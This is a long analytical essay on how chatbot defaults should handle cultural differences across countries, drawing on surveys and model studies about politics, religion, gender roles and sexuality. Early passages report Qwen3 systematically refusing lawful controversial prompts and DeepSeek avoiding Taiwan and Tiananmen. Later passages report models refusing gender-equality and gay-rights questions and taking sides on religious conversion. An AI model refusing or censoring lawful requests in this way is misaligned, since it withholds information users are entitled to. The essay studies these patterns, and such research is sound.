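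They also gave eight models 64 lawful but controversial prompts each. Outright refusals had become rare among most of the models, but Qwen3-235B-A22B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, systematically refused. FIRE adds that models from DeepSeek, another Chinese company, avoid subjects such as Taiwan, Xinjiang and the Tiananmen protests even when people use them in the West. A Brazilian student who asks one of these models about Tiananmen may therefore get an answer that follows the Chinese government's wishes.

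We can't infer what Chinese people want from these rules. Neither the free-speech survey nor Pew's 35-country study included China, and the 2024 free-speech survey also dropped Russia after the first round. Chinese optimism about AI isn't evidence of support for censorship, since people can like a chatbot that helps them at work and still be annoyed when it won't discuss politics. If a survey found that most Chinese people approved of the rules, Robinson and Tannenberg's results suggest that some of the approval could be insincere.

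India has no law specifically on AI. In a chapter on India for The Future of Free Speech (2025), Sangeeta Mahapatra explains that the government relies on older laws and on advisories to companies. Rules from 2021 require online platforms to make reasonable efforts to keep users from sharing material that is defamatory, obscene, or a threat to public order. Platforms generally have 36 hours to remove such material after a court order or a notice from a government agency. Mahapatra argues that this encourages companies to remove too much, because they risk liability if they leave something up.

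In 2024, the Indian government accused Google of breaking the law when its chatbot, Gemini, said that Prime Minister Narendra Modi had been "accused of implementing policies some experts characterized as fascist." According to FIRE, Google then restricted what Gemini could say about Modi for much of the year. The restriction withheld information that a user might ask for, so it affected the farmer's second wish rather than the third.

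Surveys give only weak support to the idea that the Indian government was acting on the public's wishes. Most Indians would let people criticize the government, although a larger share would restrict such criticism than in any other country surveyed. Indians were also among the most tolerant of deepfakes of politicians, which are far more provocative than a chatbot's report of what some experts think. But an Indian who would defend a neighbor's right to call Modi a fascist might still object when an American company's chatbot repeats the accusation to millions of people, or might accept it only if the chatbot is equally blunt about other countries' leaders.

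Researchers could ask Indians to choose among replies to a question about whether Modi is a fascist. One could report the accusation and who made it, another could add his supporters' response, a third could defend him, and a fourth could decline to answer. The same people could then choose among matching replies about the American president. If most chose the reply with both sides for each leader, they would want a chatbot that covers criticism of their prime minister and is fair to him. If they chose a reply that reports criticism of the American president but a refusal about Modi, that would be much better evidence that they want AI to defer to their own leader.

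## Religion and religious authority

Suppose a woman tells two chatbots that she is struggling with a loss. One replies that it hopes her faith will bring her strength, and the other reminds her that healing takes time. These replies are an illustration from Zhang and colleagues, not a survey result, so they don't show which reply people in any country prefer.

The religious reply is the right default in a country only if most people there want religious comfort from a machine and the chatbot guesses their faith correctly. The secular reply is easier to justify because atheists would choose it, and so might a devout widow who gets religious comfort from her priest and doesn't want a machine to presume that she believes. A mostly devout country could therefore still prefer the secular default.

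Current models tend to give secular replies. Zhang and colleagues gave 21 models everyday prompts in English, and nearly all the models' scores were on the secular and self-expressive side, a range that matched only 41 percent of people's scores. Four replies drawn from the same model included at least one traditional reply only about 15 percent of the time. Asking for four replies with diverse values raised that to 60 percent, so the models can write religious replies but seldom do so unasked. Some models gave more traditional replies in Hindi, so neighbors in Delhi could get different consolation depending on the language they typed in.

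The widow might want several things from a chatbot when religion comes up:

1. that it not offend her faith
2. that it explain her faith accurately
3. that it answer her within her faith, for example by drawing on scripture
4. that it leave rulings to clergy or scholars

If she is Catholic and asks whether she may scatter her husband's ashes, an AI following the second wish would explain what the Church teaches. Under the third, it would answer as one Catholic to another, and under the fourth, it would advise her to see her priest. The first two wishes can also conflict, because an accurate history of how people wrote and edited a scripture may offend believers who consider it the word of God.

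### Offending a faith

Most surveys cover only the first wish, and their questions are usually about what people should be free to say, not what a chatbot should do. Countries differ much more on free speech about religion than on free speech about politics. The table shows the percentage of respondents who would allow each kind of statement, using 2015 results from Pew Research Center's *People should be able to make statements that __ publicly*.

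| Country | Criticism of the government | Offense to the respondent's own religion and beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 95% | 77% |
| United Kingdom | 94% | 57% |
| Spain | 96% | 54% |
| France | 89% | 53% |
| Poland | 89% | 40% |
| Germany | 93% | 38% |
| Italy | 88% | 29% |
| Turkey | 52% | 24% |
| Jordan | 64% | 4% |
| Lebanon | 98% | 1% |

The Lebanese were the most willing of these ten publics to allow criticism of the government and the least willing to allow offense to their religion. Low tolerance for religious offense therefore reflects more than general deference to authority.

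In The Future of Free Speech's 2021 survey of 33 countries, majorities in 14 countries, including Egypt, Russia and Turkey, said the government should be able to prevent "statements that are offensive to your religion and beliefs", according to Reason.

By the 2024 round, more people in several countries, including Sweden, Poland, France, Japan and Israel, were willing to let the government prevent criticism of their own religion. The Future of Free Speech lists these countries in its summary but doesn't give the size of the increases. Sweden, France and Japan are near the secular end of the traditional versus secular-rational dimension, so national values can't explain why restrictions gained support there. One possible explanation is that nonbelievers interpret "your religion and beliefs" to include their secular convictions. Change can also be uneven within a country. Reason reports that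 tolerance for speech that offends one's religion fell by 14 points among Americans aged 18 to 34 between 2021 and 2024.

In every country in the same 2024 survey, fewer than half of respondents supported letting AI generate content that might offend religious beliefs, Mchangama writes for FIRE. Some of the objection seems to be specific to AI. In Pew Research Center's 2015 results, 77 percent of Americans and 57 percent of Britons would let people offend their religion, but fewer than half in either country would let AI generate such content in 2024. The comparison is rough because the surveys are nine years apart, and the earlier question was about people's own religion while the AI question was about religious beliefs in general.

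That difference in wording matters to a company whose chatbot serves people of different faiths. A Hindu who would forbid insults to Hinduism may tolerate insults to Islam, and a Muslim may feel the opposite way. Both would say they want their own religion protected, but the company has to decide how its chatbot should treat the two faiths.

### How rarely people raise religion themselves

In PRISM, 1,500 people were asked to write instructions for an AI, and hardly any mentioned religion. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found five requests for devoutness and two mentions of spiritual life, one for and one against. Nobody asked for forgiveness, inner harmony or meaning in life.

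These numbers are so small that they can produce odd results. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale score how controversial a value is by dividing the smaller of the counts for and against it by its total mentions. Spiritual life, with one person for it and one against, scores 0.5, the highest score possible. By this measure it is more controversial than whether an AI should seem human, which 131 people wanted and 76 opposed.

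The simplest explanation is that people may care about religion but not about what a chatbot does with it. Another is the makeup of the sample. PRISM included only 31 Muslims, so even if one in ten had asked for a devout AI, that would have added only about three requests. But the sample can't be the whole explanation, because PRISM's American and British participants included groups chosen to match each country's census, and many Americans are religious.

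The wording of the question probably matters more. Participants had two to five sentences to describe traits that an AI should show "no matter what task" it performs. Someone answering this is more likely to think of accuracy than of a conversation about a funeral. Only four people asked for anything related to health and 11 for environmental protection, but that hardly means the rest didn't care about either.

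Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale put some requests about religion in other categories. They counted one participant's wish for replies "that align with my religious viewpoints" as a request for customization, though it is almost exactly the third wish. They put objections to religious discrimination under equality. Some participants who wanted an unbiased AI named religious bodies as a possible source of bias. The count is therefore good evidence that few English-speaking online workers think of asking for a pious AI, but little evidence of how many would want religious comfort when grieving.

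### Religion in portrayals of a culture

People mention religion much more often when they are given a list that includes it. van Liemt, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI*, surveyed 5,629 people in 13 countries for Google. Participants saw 19 identities, such as family, nationality and education, and chose the three they considered most important when thinking about culture. Forty-eight percent chose "Religion or tradition", more than chose any other identity.

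*Cultural Authenticity* (MacMurray van Liemt, Davani and colleagues, 2026) draws on an open question that asked people in nine of the same countries which artifacts, practices or other attributes of their culture they considered most important. An AI model sorted the answers into categories, including religious rituals. The table shows how different the two results are.

| Country | Chose "religion or tradition" from the list | Religious rituals as a share of labels on open answers |
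|---|---|---|
| Cameroon | 71% | Not included |
| Indonesia | 68% | 3.5% |
| Nigeria | 60% | Not included |
| India | 57% | 9.9% |
| United Arab Emirates | 55% | Not included |
| Brazil | 53% | 3.0% |
| Mexico | 51% | 1.3% |
| Germany | 50% | 3.4% |
| Japan | 43% | 2.8% |
| France | 40% | 4.1% |
| United States | 40% | Not included |
| Italy | 32% | 1.5% |
| South Korea | 32% | 0.8% |

The percentages in the two columns measure different things, but the countries should rank similarly in both if both reflect the importance of religion. Yet Indonesia is far above France in the first column and slightly below it in the second. The way the model sorted the answers probably explains much of this difference. A Japanese participant listed shrines, temples, visits to graves and the Buddhist festival of Obon, and the model labeled the answer as architecture, events, customs and values. It labeled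 an Indian answer that named two Hindu holy sites as architecture. Architecture made up 45 percent of all labels on average, and some of those labels were clearly given to places of worship.

MacMurray van Liemt and colleagues checked 258 of the labeled answers and found that 97 percent of the labels were accurate. This check can find wrong labels but not missing ones. For example, the label "architecture" counts as accurate for an answer about a shrine, because a shrine is a building, even though the answer never receives a label for religion.

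The list has the opposite problem, because it combines religion with tradition. A German who never goes to church may have chosen that option because of traditions such as Christmas markets. van Liemt and colleagues write that the option ranked in the top three in every country, but in South Korea it tied for fourth with education. The Cameroonian figure comes from only 56 people, with a margin of error of about 12 points. None of the Nigerian respondents were over 34, and the Indian respondents took the survey in English.

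van Liemt and colleagues also asked whether any aspect of people's culture should never appear in generative AI, and they conclude that religion and tradition are among the main areas where such limits matter. This supports the first two wishes: people for whom religion is central to their culture have a reason to want AI to treat it accurately and without insult. But a Nigerian who wants an accurate picture of a church service may have no wish for a chatbot to pray with her.

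### Who should answer a believer

Neither PRISM nor the free-speech survey asked believers whether a chatbot should give religious guidance. The evidence on the third and fourth wishes comes from smaller studies, which can show the reasons people give but not how common those reasons are.

Participants in *Value-Sensitive AI for Prayer* (2026) saw advantages in asking an AI for guidance, because it is outside their social circle and they wouldn't have to worry about their reputation. Many doubted that it could stay impartial. One feared that debating with an AI could "position the system between the user and God", and another feared that small changes in its wording could redirect a person's prayers or expose them to cult-like influence. Some participants disliked having any technology in their relationship with God, even if its guidance was neutral.

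*Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) describes an online discussion in which someone asked whether it was a sin to seek clarity from ChatGPT, and another person urged them to turn to God, scripture and human counsel instead. Several people warned that chatbots tell users what they want to hear, whereas a religious tradition may tell them what they need to hear. Others used AI to criticize religious doctrines and treated its replies as a kind of logical authority. One of them later noticed that the AI seemed only to confirm conclusions they had already reached.

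Companies could address some of these objections by training a chatbot to be less flattering or by having scholars check its account of a doctrine. Neither change would satisfy someone who believes that guidance has to come from a person who shares the faith.

Statements by religious leaders can't show what their followers want. A bishop who tells people to bring moral questions to a priest is saying what he thinks they should do, and he has an interest in keeping that role for priests. Many people in his diocese may already ask a chatbot first. The fourth wish also means different things in different traditions. The Catholic Church has a pope and bishops who can settle what it teaches, but Sunni Muslims have no equivalent, and two qualified scholars may give the same person different rulings. A chatbot that refers a Sunni user to "a scholar" leaves open which one, but naming one would mean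 taking a side.

The third wish is hardest to satisfy when a user is thinking of changing faiths. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (Israelsen, Carty and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models with a user who had belonged to one religion for life, now felt drawn to another, and asked for the model's thoughts. It covered all 182 ordered pairs of 14 religious or nonreligious identities, so each change was tested in both directions. Another model, GPT-5.4, rated each reply from 1 (strongly discouraging) to 7 (strongly encouraging), and its ratings agreed closely with those of six human raters on a sample of 28 replies.

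The researchers measured asymmetry as the gap between the average rating of a model's replies about joining a religion and the average for its replies about leaving it. All 20 models had gaps. On average, they favored Catholicism, Sikhism and the Bahá'í faith, and disfavored atheism, agnosticism and Jehovah's Witnesses. So the models' secular lean on everyday prompts didn't carry over to advice about conversion.

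Some replies made religious claims of their own. Grok 4.20 suggested that a lasting attraction to Christianity might be what Christians call grace. Gemini 3.1 Pro told a Hindu drawn to the Bahá'í faith that the change was a harmonious evolution rather than a rejection of the past. A Hindu priest might disagree, and a user who wants clergy to make religious rulings would think the model had overstepped.

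Israelsen and colleagues take no position on whether a chatbot should encourage or discourage conversion, and they note that some unequal treatment may be legitimate, since some religions don't accept new members. A model that encouraged every conversion equally would suit people who see religion as a personal choice, but it could appall parents who think leaving the faith betrays the family.

### Devout and secular people in the same country

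How much of the disagreement is between countries, rather than within them, depends on the question. In van Liemt and colleagues' survey, country accounts for only about 5 percent of the variance in whether people chose religion or tradition. The same calculation gives about 22 percent for 14 of the publics in Pew's table on offensive statements, counted equally. The two calculations cover different sets of countries, but the contrast remains in the four they share (France, Germany, Italy and the United States), where the shares are about 2 and 13 percent.

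Devoutness divides people within countries. Pew Research Center's *Support for Democratic Principles* (2015) reports that in 34 nations, people who consider religion very important in their own lives are more likely to consider it very important to live in a country with religious freedom. The gap is more than 25 points in countries as different as Pakistan and Japan. But freedom to practice a religion is different from protection from insults to it, and devoutness doesn't fully explain how countries differ on insults. Americans are more religious than the French on average, yet 77 percent of them would allow offense to their own religion, compared with 53 percent of the French. National traditions of free speech probably matter, so the wish for protection from insults depends strongly on the country.

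Devoutness is more likely to matter for the third wish, although no survey has tested this with the grieving woman's request. Suppose that 80 percent of devout people and 10 percent of secular people would want the religious reply in two invented countries, Aland and Boria. If 20 percent of Alanders and 70 percent of Borians are devout, 24 percent of Alanders and 59 percent of Borians would want it. The countries would look very different only because Boria has a larger share of devout people, since each group's views are the same in both countries.

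A default based on the majority in each country would give the wrong reply to 24 percent of Alanders and 41 percent of Borians. Basing the reply on whether each user is devout would reduce those figures to 12 and 17 percent. But the grieving woman hasn't told the chatbot whether she believes in God, and she may not want its first reply to be a question about her religion.

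## Gender roles and sexuality

A chatbot often has as little information about a user's marriage or sexuality as about their faith. A question about contraception may come from a married woman, a teenager or a worried father, and people may disagree about what the chatbot should tell each of them. They may also object to some kinds of reply but not others. For example, a mother who thinks wives should put their families first might still want her daughter to get accurate information about the pill.

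| Request | Example | What publics may disagree about | Comparison of countries on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice that assumes roles for men and women | A nurse asks whether to accept a promotion | Whether her job matters as much as her husband's | The Community Alignment survey had prompts on gender roles, but its main results leave them out |
| Information on homosexuality or contraception | A student asks how the pill works | Whether young or unmarried people should have it | None from the main exercises |
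| Support for a gay or transgender user | A boy of 16 asks how to tell his parents he is gay | Whether to reassure him or discourage him | None from the main exercises |
| Sexual content | An adult asks for an erotic story | Whether AI should write it at all | Meta's 2023 forum covered romance with chatbots in four countries |

Most other evidence on these subjects is about general attitudes, such as what people think of same-sex marriage or what they would let others say in public. It can suggest where publics might disagree about AI, but it doesn't show which replies they want from it.

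### A nurse's promotion

A nurse with two small children earns $400 a month, and her husband earns $700. Her hospital offers to make her head nurse for $600, but she would have to work night shifts and pay a sitter $150. She asks a chatbot whether she should accept.

| Reply | Advice | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional | Stay in your present job while the children are small, because they need their mother at night, and let your husband have the last word | He provides for the family and she cares for it |
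| Balanced | After paying the sitter you would gain $50 a month, so weigh that against the tiring nights, your future career and what each of you wants | The couple can divide the work however they like |
| Egalitarian | Ask your husband to look after the children on those nights, which would raise the gain to $200 | Both careers matter equally, and so does both parents' time |

The replies can contain the same facts and still differ on who should adjust. Even the balanced reply isn't neutral to someone who believes a husband should decide, because it gives his wishes no more weight than his wife's. The nurse might also choose the traditional reply without believing in it, because she fears how her husband would react to the egalitarian one.

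For the Community Alignment survey, Zhang and colleagues wrote traditional, balanced and progressive replies to prompts on gender roles. Their main analysis covers only the two Inglehart-Welzel axes, so it doesn't show whether Indians chose the traditional replies more often than the French did. About 1,000 people per country answered each prompt, which is enough to make that comparison, since the percentages for a single prompt would be accurate to within about three points.

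The team's separate Community Alignment dataset is public and may allow a comparison between countries. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 sets of replies, and 44 percent of the judgments come with a written explanation. An explanation could show whether someone chose a reply for its view of marriage or because it was easier to read. But ten people are too few to compare countries on one prompt, so researchers would need to combine many prompts about gender and check that people in each country had judged replies to similar prompts.

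Pew Research Center surveyed 38 countries in 2015, and in every one except Burkina Faso, at least half of respondents considered it important for women to have the same rights as men. A developer can learn little about the nurse's question from this general support, since a couple can believe in equal rights and still agree that the woman should be the one at home at night.

### Speaking in favor of homosexual relationships

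The 2021 free-speech survey provides the broadest comparison on homosexuality. The table groups its 33 countries by the percentage of respondents who would allow public statements supporting homosexual relationships, as reported by Skaaning and Krishnarajan.

| Would allow | Countries |
|---|---|
| Under 50% | Pakistan 27, Egypt 30, Tunisia 30, Nigeria 32, Russia 36, Indonesia 40, Kenya 41, Malaysia 41 |
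| 50% to 69% | Turkey 51, Lebanon 59, India 64 |
| 70% to 79% | South Korea 71, Philippines 73, South Africa 76 |
| 80% or more | Israel 81, Brazil 82, Australia 83, Hungary 84, Mexico 84, Poland 85, United States 85, France 86, Norway 86, Venezuela 86, Germany 87, Taiwan 87, Czech Republic 88, Japan 88, Argentina 90, Spain 90, United Kingdom 90, Denmark 91, Sweden 91 |

Reason's *The World Loves Free Speech—Except When They're Offended* lists majorities for letting the government prevent such statements in Kenya, Malaysia, Nigeria, Pakistan, Russia and Tunisia. Its table also implies majorities in Egypt and Indonesia, because the survey's two answers add up to 100 percent. A country's main religion doesn't fully explain the pattern, since Kenya and Russia are mostly Christian and narrow majorities in Turkey and Lebanon would allow the statements.

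The figures for the most restrictive countries could overstate or understate tolerance. Online samples in Nigeria include too many educated city dwellers, who may be more tolerant than other Nigerians. But some people who would allow the statements may have been afraid to say so. The survey's two list experiments covered criticism of the government and of religion, so they don't measure how common this fear was.

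People who would allow a statement don't necessarily agree with it. GZERO Media's *A world still divided on LGBTQ rights* (2026) puts support for same-sex marriage at 92 percent in Sweden and 2 percent in Nigeria. If both Nigerian figures are roughly right, most Nigerians who would let someone defend homosexual relationships oppose same-sex marriage. They might accept a chatbot that explains what homosexuality is but object to one that praises it.

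Other common questions measure acceptance only indirectly. The Advocate reports that 5 percent of Lebanese people told Gallup their country was a good place for gay and lesbian people, compared with 93 percent of Icelanders. Someone could say no because she disapproves of gay people or because she knows her neighbors treat them badly. Pew Research Center gives a similar warning about its 2024 question on how comfortable people would be if their child came out as gay. A father may be uncomfortable because he fears for his son's safety, and he might welcome a chatbot that helped his son stay safe.

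### Changes since 2021, and the gap between women and men

The Future of Free Speech reports that by October 2024, people in India, Lebanon, South Africa, the United States and Mexico had become more willing to let the government prevent statements that approve of homosexual relationships. The 2024 round didn't include Russia or Egypt, two of the eight most restrictive countries in the earlier results.

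Tolerance of these statements fell most among young Americans, with Reason reporting a 20-point drop among people aged 18 to 34. Careless answers are unlikely to explain the whole drop. Even if every young American had favored allowing the statements in 2021, 40 percent would have had to answer at random in 2024 to lower support to 80 percent. Partisanship doesn't explain much of the disagreement either, since 83 percent of Kamala Harris voters and 78 percent of Donald Trump voters would still allow the statements.

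Women were more willing than men to allow statements that approve of homosexual relationships, but less willing to allow statements that insult the flag or offend minorities or the respondent's own religion. So women's greater willingness to allow statements approving of homosexual relationships doesn't come from a general tendency to favor free speech.

Young women and men also disagree about what companies should do. In an online survey of 19,028 adults in 26 countries, 58 percent of Generation Z women and 34 percent of Generation Z men wanted companies to actively promote equality for LGBT people (Ipsos, 2025). The survey wasn't about AI, but it suggests a chatbot that volunteered support for gay rights would please many young women and irritate many young men in the same country.

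### Whether country matters most on this subject

The free-speech survey asked about several kinds of statement in the same format, so its results can be used to compare how much country matters for each. For statements about homosexual relationships, the national figures average 70 percent, so the total variance in individual answers is 0.70 × 0.30, or about 0.21. The variance between the national figures is about 0.049, or 23 percent of the total. The table gives this share for four kinds of statement, counting each country equally. It also shows how often a guess at a person's answer would be correct using the most common answer worldwide, and how often using the most common answer in that person's country.

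| Statement | Variance between countries | Correct guesses without knowing the country | Correct guesses knowing the country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports homosexual relationships | 23% | 70% | 78% |
| Offends the respondent's religion or beliefs | 15% | 54% | 68% |
| Offends minority groups | 8% | 55% | 63% |
| Criticizes the government | 6% | 87% | 87% |

Country accounts for more of the variance on statements about homosexual relationships than on any others. Palikot, Haas and Kryś found a similar pattern in the World Values Survey, where country accounted for more of the variance on sexuality than on religion or science.

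National averages differ most on sexuality, but knowing someone's country improves a guess about their view more on religion, by 14 points rather than 8. Most people in 25 of the 33 countries would allow support for homosexual relationships, so knowing the country changes the guess only in the other eight. On offense to religion, it changes the guess in 14 countries. Sexuality therefore isn't necessarily the subject on which a company would gain most from setting defaults by country.

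It is also unclear whether the differences carry over to opinions about AI. In Meta's 2023 forum, support for letting informed users have a romance with a chatbot was almost the same in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. But in each of these countries, between 82 and 90 percent of people would also allow statements in favor of homosexual relationships, so their similar answers about chatbots don't show that Pakistanis would agree. The Community Alignment survey couldn't show this either, even with its gender-role results, because neither it nor the forum included any of the eight countries where most people would restrict such statements.

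Even less evidence exists on sexual content. OpenAI found that people agreed less with its rules on sexual content than with its rules on honesty, but its samples were too small to compare most countries. In Pew Research Center's *Global support for principle of free expression* (2015), 52 percent of Americans would let people make sexually explicit statements in public, and Americans were more tolerant than people elsewhere. An erotic story that an adult privately requests from an AI raises different concerns, since nobody else has to read it. Someone who would ban sexually explicit public statements might not mind the story, or might object because a child could request one too.

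### When the majority and the user want different things

A 16-year-old boy in Pakistan tells a chatbot that he thinks he is gay and asks whether something is wrong with him. In the 2021 survey, 73 percent of Pakistanis said they would let the government prevent public support for homosexual relationships. If a company had its chatbot condemn him or refuse to talk for that reason, the boy would suffer nearly all the harm, and he may have nobody else he can safely ask. A national survey is also unlikely to reflect his needs, because gay people are a small minority of its participants.

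His parents could reply that the conversation is their business too, because they are responsible for raising him and a foreign company is teaching him about sex and family without their consent. American parents might be just as angry if a Pakistani company's chatbot told their daughter that a good wife obeys her husband.

Most of the ten models Wightman and colleagues tested either refused to answer questions about gender equality and gay rights or answered in favor of equality. Across a wider range of social and political questions, the average Swede's agreement with the models, on a scale from 0 to 1, was about 0.09 higher than the average Bulgarian's, while women's was only about 0.01 higher than men's. The gap between countries suggests that a single default will be further from the views of some publics than others, though agreeing with a model's opinions isn't the same as being satisfied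 with its advice.

Counting how many users prefer each reply can't fully settle the nurse's case either. If 70 percent of women in her position want the traditional reply, an egalitarian default will give most of them advice they don't want. That advice may start a quarrel or offend a woman who is proud of how she cares for her family. A traditional default will disappoint fewer women, but it may persuade some to turn down a promotion they wanted and won't be offered again.

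A chatbot's replies should sometimes differ between countries because local conditions differ, whatever the majority thinks. GZERO Media reports that 65 countries criminalize same-sex relationships between consenting adults. Encouraging a boy to tell his parents he is gay might help him in Stockholm but endanger him in one of those countries. To support boys in both places equally, a company would need its chatbot to give them different advice about whom to tell.

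In a paper on the 2021 survey's implications for social media, Justitia, the Danish think tank that conducted the survey, concludes that no content rules can satisfy all users and governments. It suggests that platforms use international human rights law as a common reference. An AI company that did the same would have a reason to answer the boy's question even where most people disapprove. Human rights law would help less with the nurse's question, because it covers her right to take the job but not whether she should take it.

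## One global model, country defaults or user settings

A shopkeeper asks a chatbot to assess his plan to open a second shop. The plan is bad, and the chatbot could say so bluntly or gently. The company that built the chatbot could set one level of bluntness for the whole world, set one for each country, or let the shopkeeper choose. It could also combine these, for example by giving each country a default that users can change.

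### How much misfit each choice leaves

Suppose people rate from 0 to 10 how blunt they want a chatbot to be. Misfit is the squared distance between what a user wants and what the user gets. If everyone gets the same default, then:

average misfit = total variance + (default − average of what users want)²

The best single default is therefore the world average, which leaves misfit equal to the total variance. Setting the default to each country's own average leaves only the variance within countries. Country defaults remove a share of the misfit equal to the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the total variance that lies between countries. If the correlation is 0.1, they remove 10 percent of the misfit.

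The best choice may therefore differ by subject. In the World Values Survey, differences between countries typically accounted for 31 percent of the variation in answers on sexuality and 9 percent on science and technology. If preferences about chatbots are similar, country defaults would help over three times as much on sexuality as on science and technology.

User settings could remove all the misfit, but only for people who use them. The next table assumes that a quarter of users set the chatbot to exactly what they want, and that these users are typical of the rest. It shows the remaining misfit as a percentage of the misfit under a single default set at the world average.

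| Intraclass correlation | Country defaults | One default plus user settings | Country defaults plus user settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 75% | 68% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 75% | 45% |

Under these assumptions, settings do more than country defaults whenever the share of people who use them is larger than the intraclass correlation.

A company's actual default may be far from the world average, and correcting that can matter more than adding country defaults or user settings. Suppose the average person wants a bluntness of 5 in Aland and 7 in Boria, two invented countries, and the variance within each country is 5. With equal numbers of users, the world average is 6 and the total variance is 6. A default of 3 would leave a misfit of 6 + 3² = 15. Moving it to 6 would remove 9 points of misfit, and separate country defaults would then remove only 1 more.

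An average can also be a poor compromise. If half of users want a 2 and half want a 10, a default of 6 has the lowest misfit, but nobody asked for a 6. The formula also treats every subject as equally important, although a reply that is too blunt does less harm than one that leaves out a medical warning.

### One default for everyone

With a single default, people in different countries get the same answer to the same question, so nobody gets a worse account of vaccines because of where they live. Researchers have only one version to check for errors. A government that wants a chatbot to favor it would also have to ask for a new national version, rather than a small change to an existing one.

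The case for one global model is strongest for accuracy, which people in many countries want. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) lets localization, meaning adaptation to a country, change a reply's language or tone but not the substance or balance of its facts.

The main objection to a single default is that it isn't neutral. The 21 models that Zhang and colleagues tested leaned secular and self-expressive in English, and only 41 percent of people scored at or above the models' lowest scores on both axes.

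The figure is a rough guide to how many people the models suit, because each person's score came from only a few choices. Someone who chose at random three or four times per axis would have about a 40 percent chance of scoring at or above the balanced point on both axes. If the models' lowest scores were near that point, people with no preferences would have matched the models about as often as the participants did.

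The figure also leaves out every case where someone chose the Meta model's ordinary reply, so it may understate how happy many people are with current models. The evidence that the models lean one way is much stronger, because the researchers repeated the test 20 times for each model.

The lean also depends on language. It was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models moved toward traditional and survival values in Hindi. Asked to introduce a paper on the importance of Wikipedia, one small Meta model emphasized inclusivity and civic engagement in English, but in Hindi it emphasized that Wikipedia is free and saves time. A company that sets one default may therefore unintentionally give Hindi and English speakers different defaults.

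Eriksson and colleagues found another sign that models' defaults lean toward the United States. They asked four models to rate everyday behavior, such as laughing at a funeral, first without naming a society and then for each of 90 societies. For three of the models, the ratings without a named society were closest to the model's own estimates for the United States. For the fourth, the United States came second. But the default ratings were not especially close to those of real Americans, which ranked between 4th and 24th in closeness, depending on the model.

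### Why ordinary preference data hides the problem

Asking more people which replies they prefer may not correct the lean, because people can't choose a kind of reply they aren't shown. Developers usually have a model write each reply independently, and sets of four written this way included a traditional reply only about 15 percent of the time. If the chance were the same for every prompt, each reply would have about a 4 percent chance of being traditional (1 − 0.96⁴ ≈ 0.15).

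A person who wants a traditional reply would usually have only secular ones to choose from. They would have to pick one for its clarity or warmth, and a model trained on that choice would learn about those qualities rather than tradition. Asking a million more people to choose wouldn't help much. Making the model choose its words more randomly wouldn't help much either, since Zhang and colleagues found that this didn't reliably produce a wider range of values.

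Their solution is negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of reply makes similar replies less likely. They did this by asking a model for four responses "that represent diverse values." This made traditional replies much more common, and the share of four-response sets with a reply expressing survival values rose from 30 to 53 percent.

They then tested whether models could learn more from these sets. They took prompts from PRISM and had an AI judge play a user who always wanted one value, such as tradition. The judge picked the reply that fit that value best, and the researchers trained models on its choices. The judge then compared replies from the trained and original models. A win rate of 50 percent means training made no difference. The table shows the results for a large Meta model trained with direct preference optimization, a common method that makes preferred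 replies more likely and rejected ones less likely.

| Value the judge wanted | Independent replies from one model | Independent replies from 21 models | Deliberately different replies from one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 51% | 52% | 64% |
| Traditional | 50% | 53% | 82% |
| Self-expression | 59% | 62% | 87% |
| Survival | 58% | 60% | 85% |

Using 21 models instead of one made little difference because they all leaned the same way. Deliberately varying one model's replies made a large difference. The gain was smallest for secular values, perhaps because the model already expressed them. Win rates for those values ranged from 55 to 70 percent across the three training methods.

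The judge was an AI model applying one fixed preference, so real people might not prefer the trained models. But these win rates show that a company can collect a lot of preference data and still learn almost nothing about whether users want traditional replies. This is why the Community Alignment dataset uses deliberately varied replies.

### A default for each country

Country defaults can help people in small countries the most. Suppose Aland has 90 percent of the users and Boria has 10 percent. The average user now wants a bluntness of 5.2, and a default at that level would leave a misfit of about 5 in Aland and 8.2 in Boria. Separate defaults would reduce the total misfit by only 7 percent but the Borians' misfit by 39 percent. A company that looked only at the worldwide total might decide country defaults weren't worth the trouble.

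Participants in Meta's forums preferred culturally tailored agents, which also partly supports country defaults. But they wanted agents to ask about users' norms rather than assume them, and a country default assumes them. A company using country defaults would have to decide whether a Brazilian student in Tokyo should get the Brazilian or the Japanese one. It would also need to know what each public wants, and tests of whether models can adapt to a country have had mixed results.

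#### Training on survey answers

In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) turned answers from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart into training data. They selected 100 respondents from each of 20 countries to match the country's population by sex, age and education. AI models then used each person's answers to write everyday dilemmas, each with one reply that fit the person's values and one that didn't. This produced about 500,000 comparisons.

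The researchers then trained a separate version of a small Meta model for each of five countries: India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. To test the versions, they used scores from GLOBE, a study of about 17,300 middle managers in 62 societies. GLOBE rates societies on nine dimensions, such as acceptance of hierarchy and concern for the future. Each version answered 900 dilemmas, and another model rated its answers on the same dimensions.

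Training reduced the average distance from the country's scores by between 15.7 percent in Japan and 27.7 percent in India. Telling the original model which country the user was from reduced it by 1.4 to 6.3 percent, a change small enough to be due to chance. Even giving the model the country's GLOBE scores often did not help.

Agarwal and colleagues also asked 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan to compare replies without knowing which model wrote them. People chose the trained version over the original model 72 percent of the time in India, 71 percent in Japan and 58 percent in Brazil, though the Brazil result could be due to chance. They chose it over a model trained on the Community Alignment dataset 62 percent of the time in India and 52 percent in Brazil.

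However, the evaluators chose which reply was "more typical of values commonly held" in their country, not which they would rather receive. A young Indian could find a reply typically Indian and dislike it for that reason. The researchers also selected the 36 prompts on which the two models' scores differed most, so the difference would be harder to notice in ordinary use.

The trained versions also remained much more alike than the countries are, keeping only about 18 percent of the variation between GLOBE profiles, or 30 percent with a simpler training method. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from correcting a lean that was wrong for all five countries, as moving Aland and Boria's shared default from 3 to 6 would. Researchers could check this by testing the Indian version against Brazil's scores. If it did nearly as well as the Brazilian version, a better global default would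 provide most of the benefit.

#### Telling a model where the user lives

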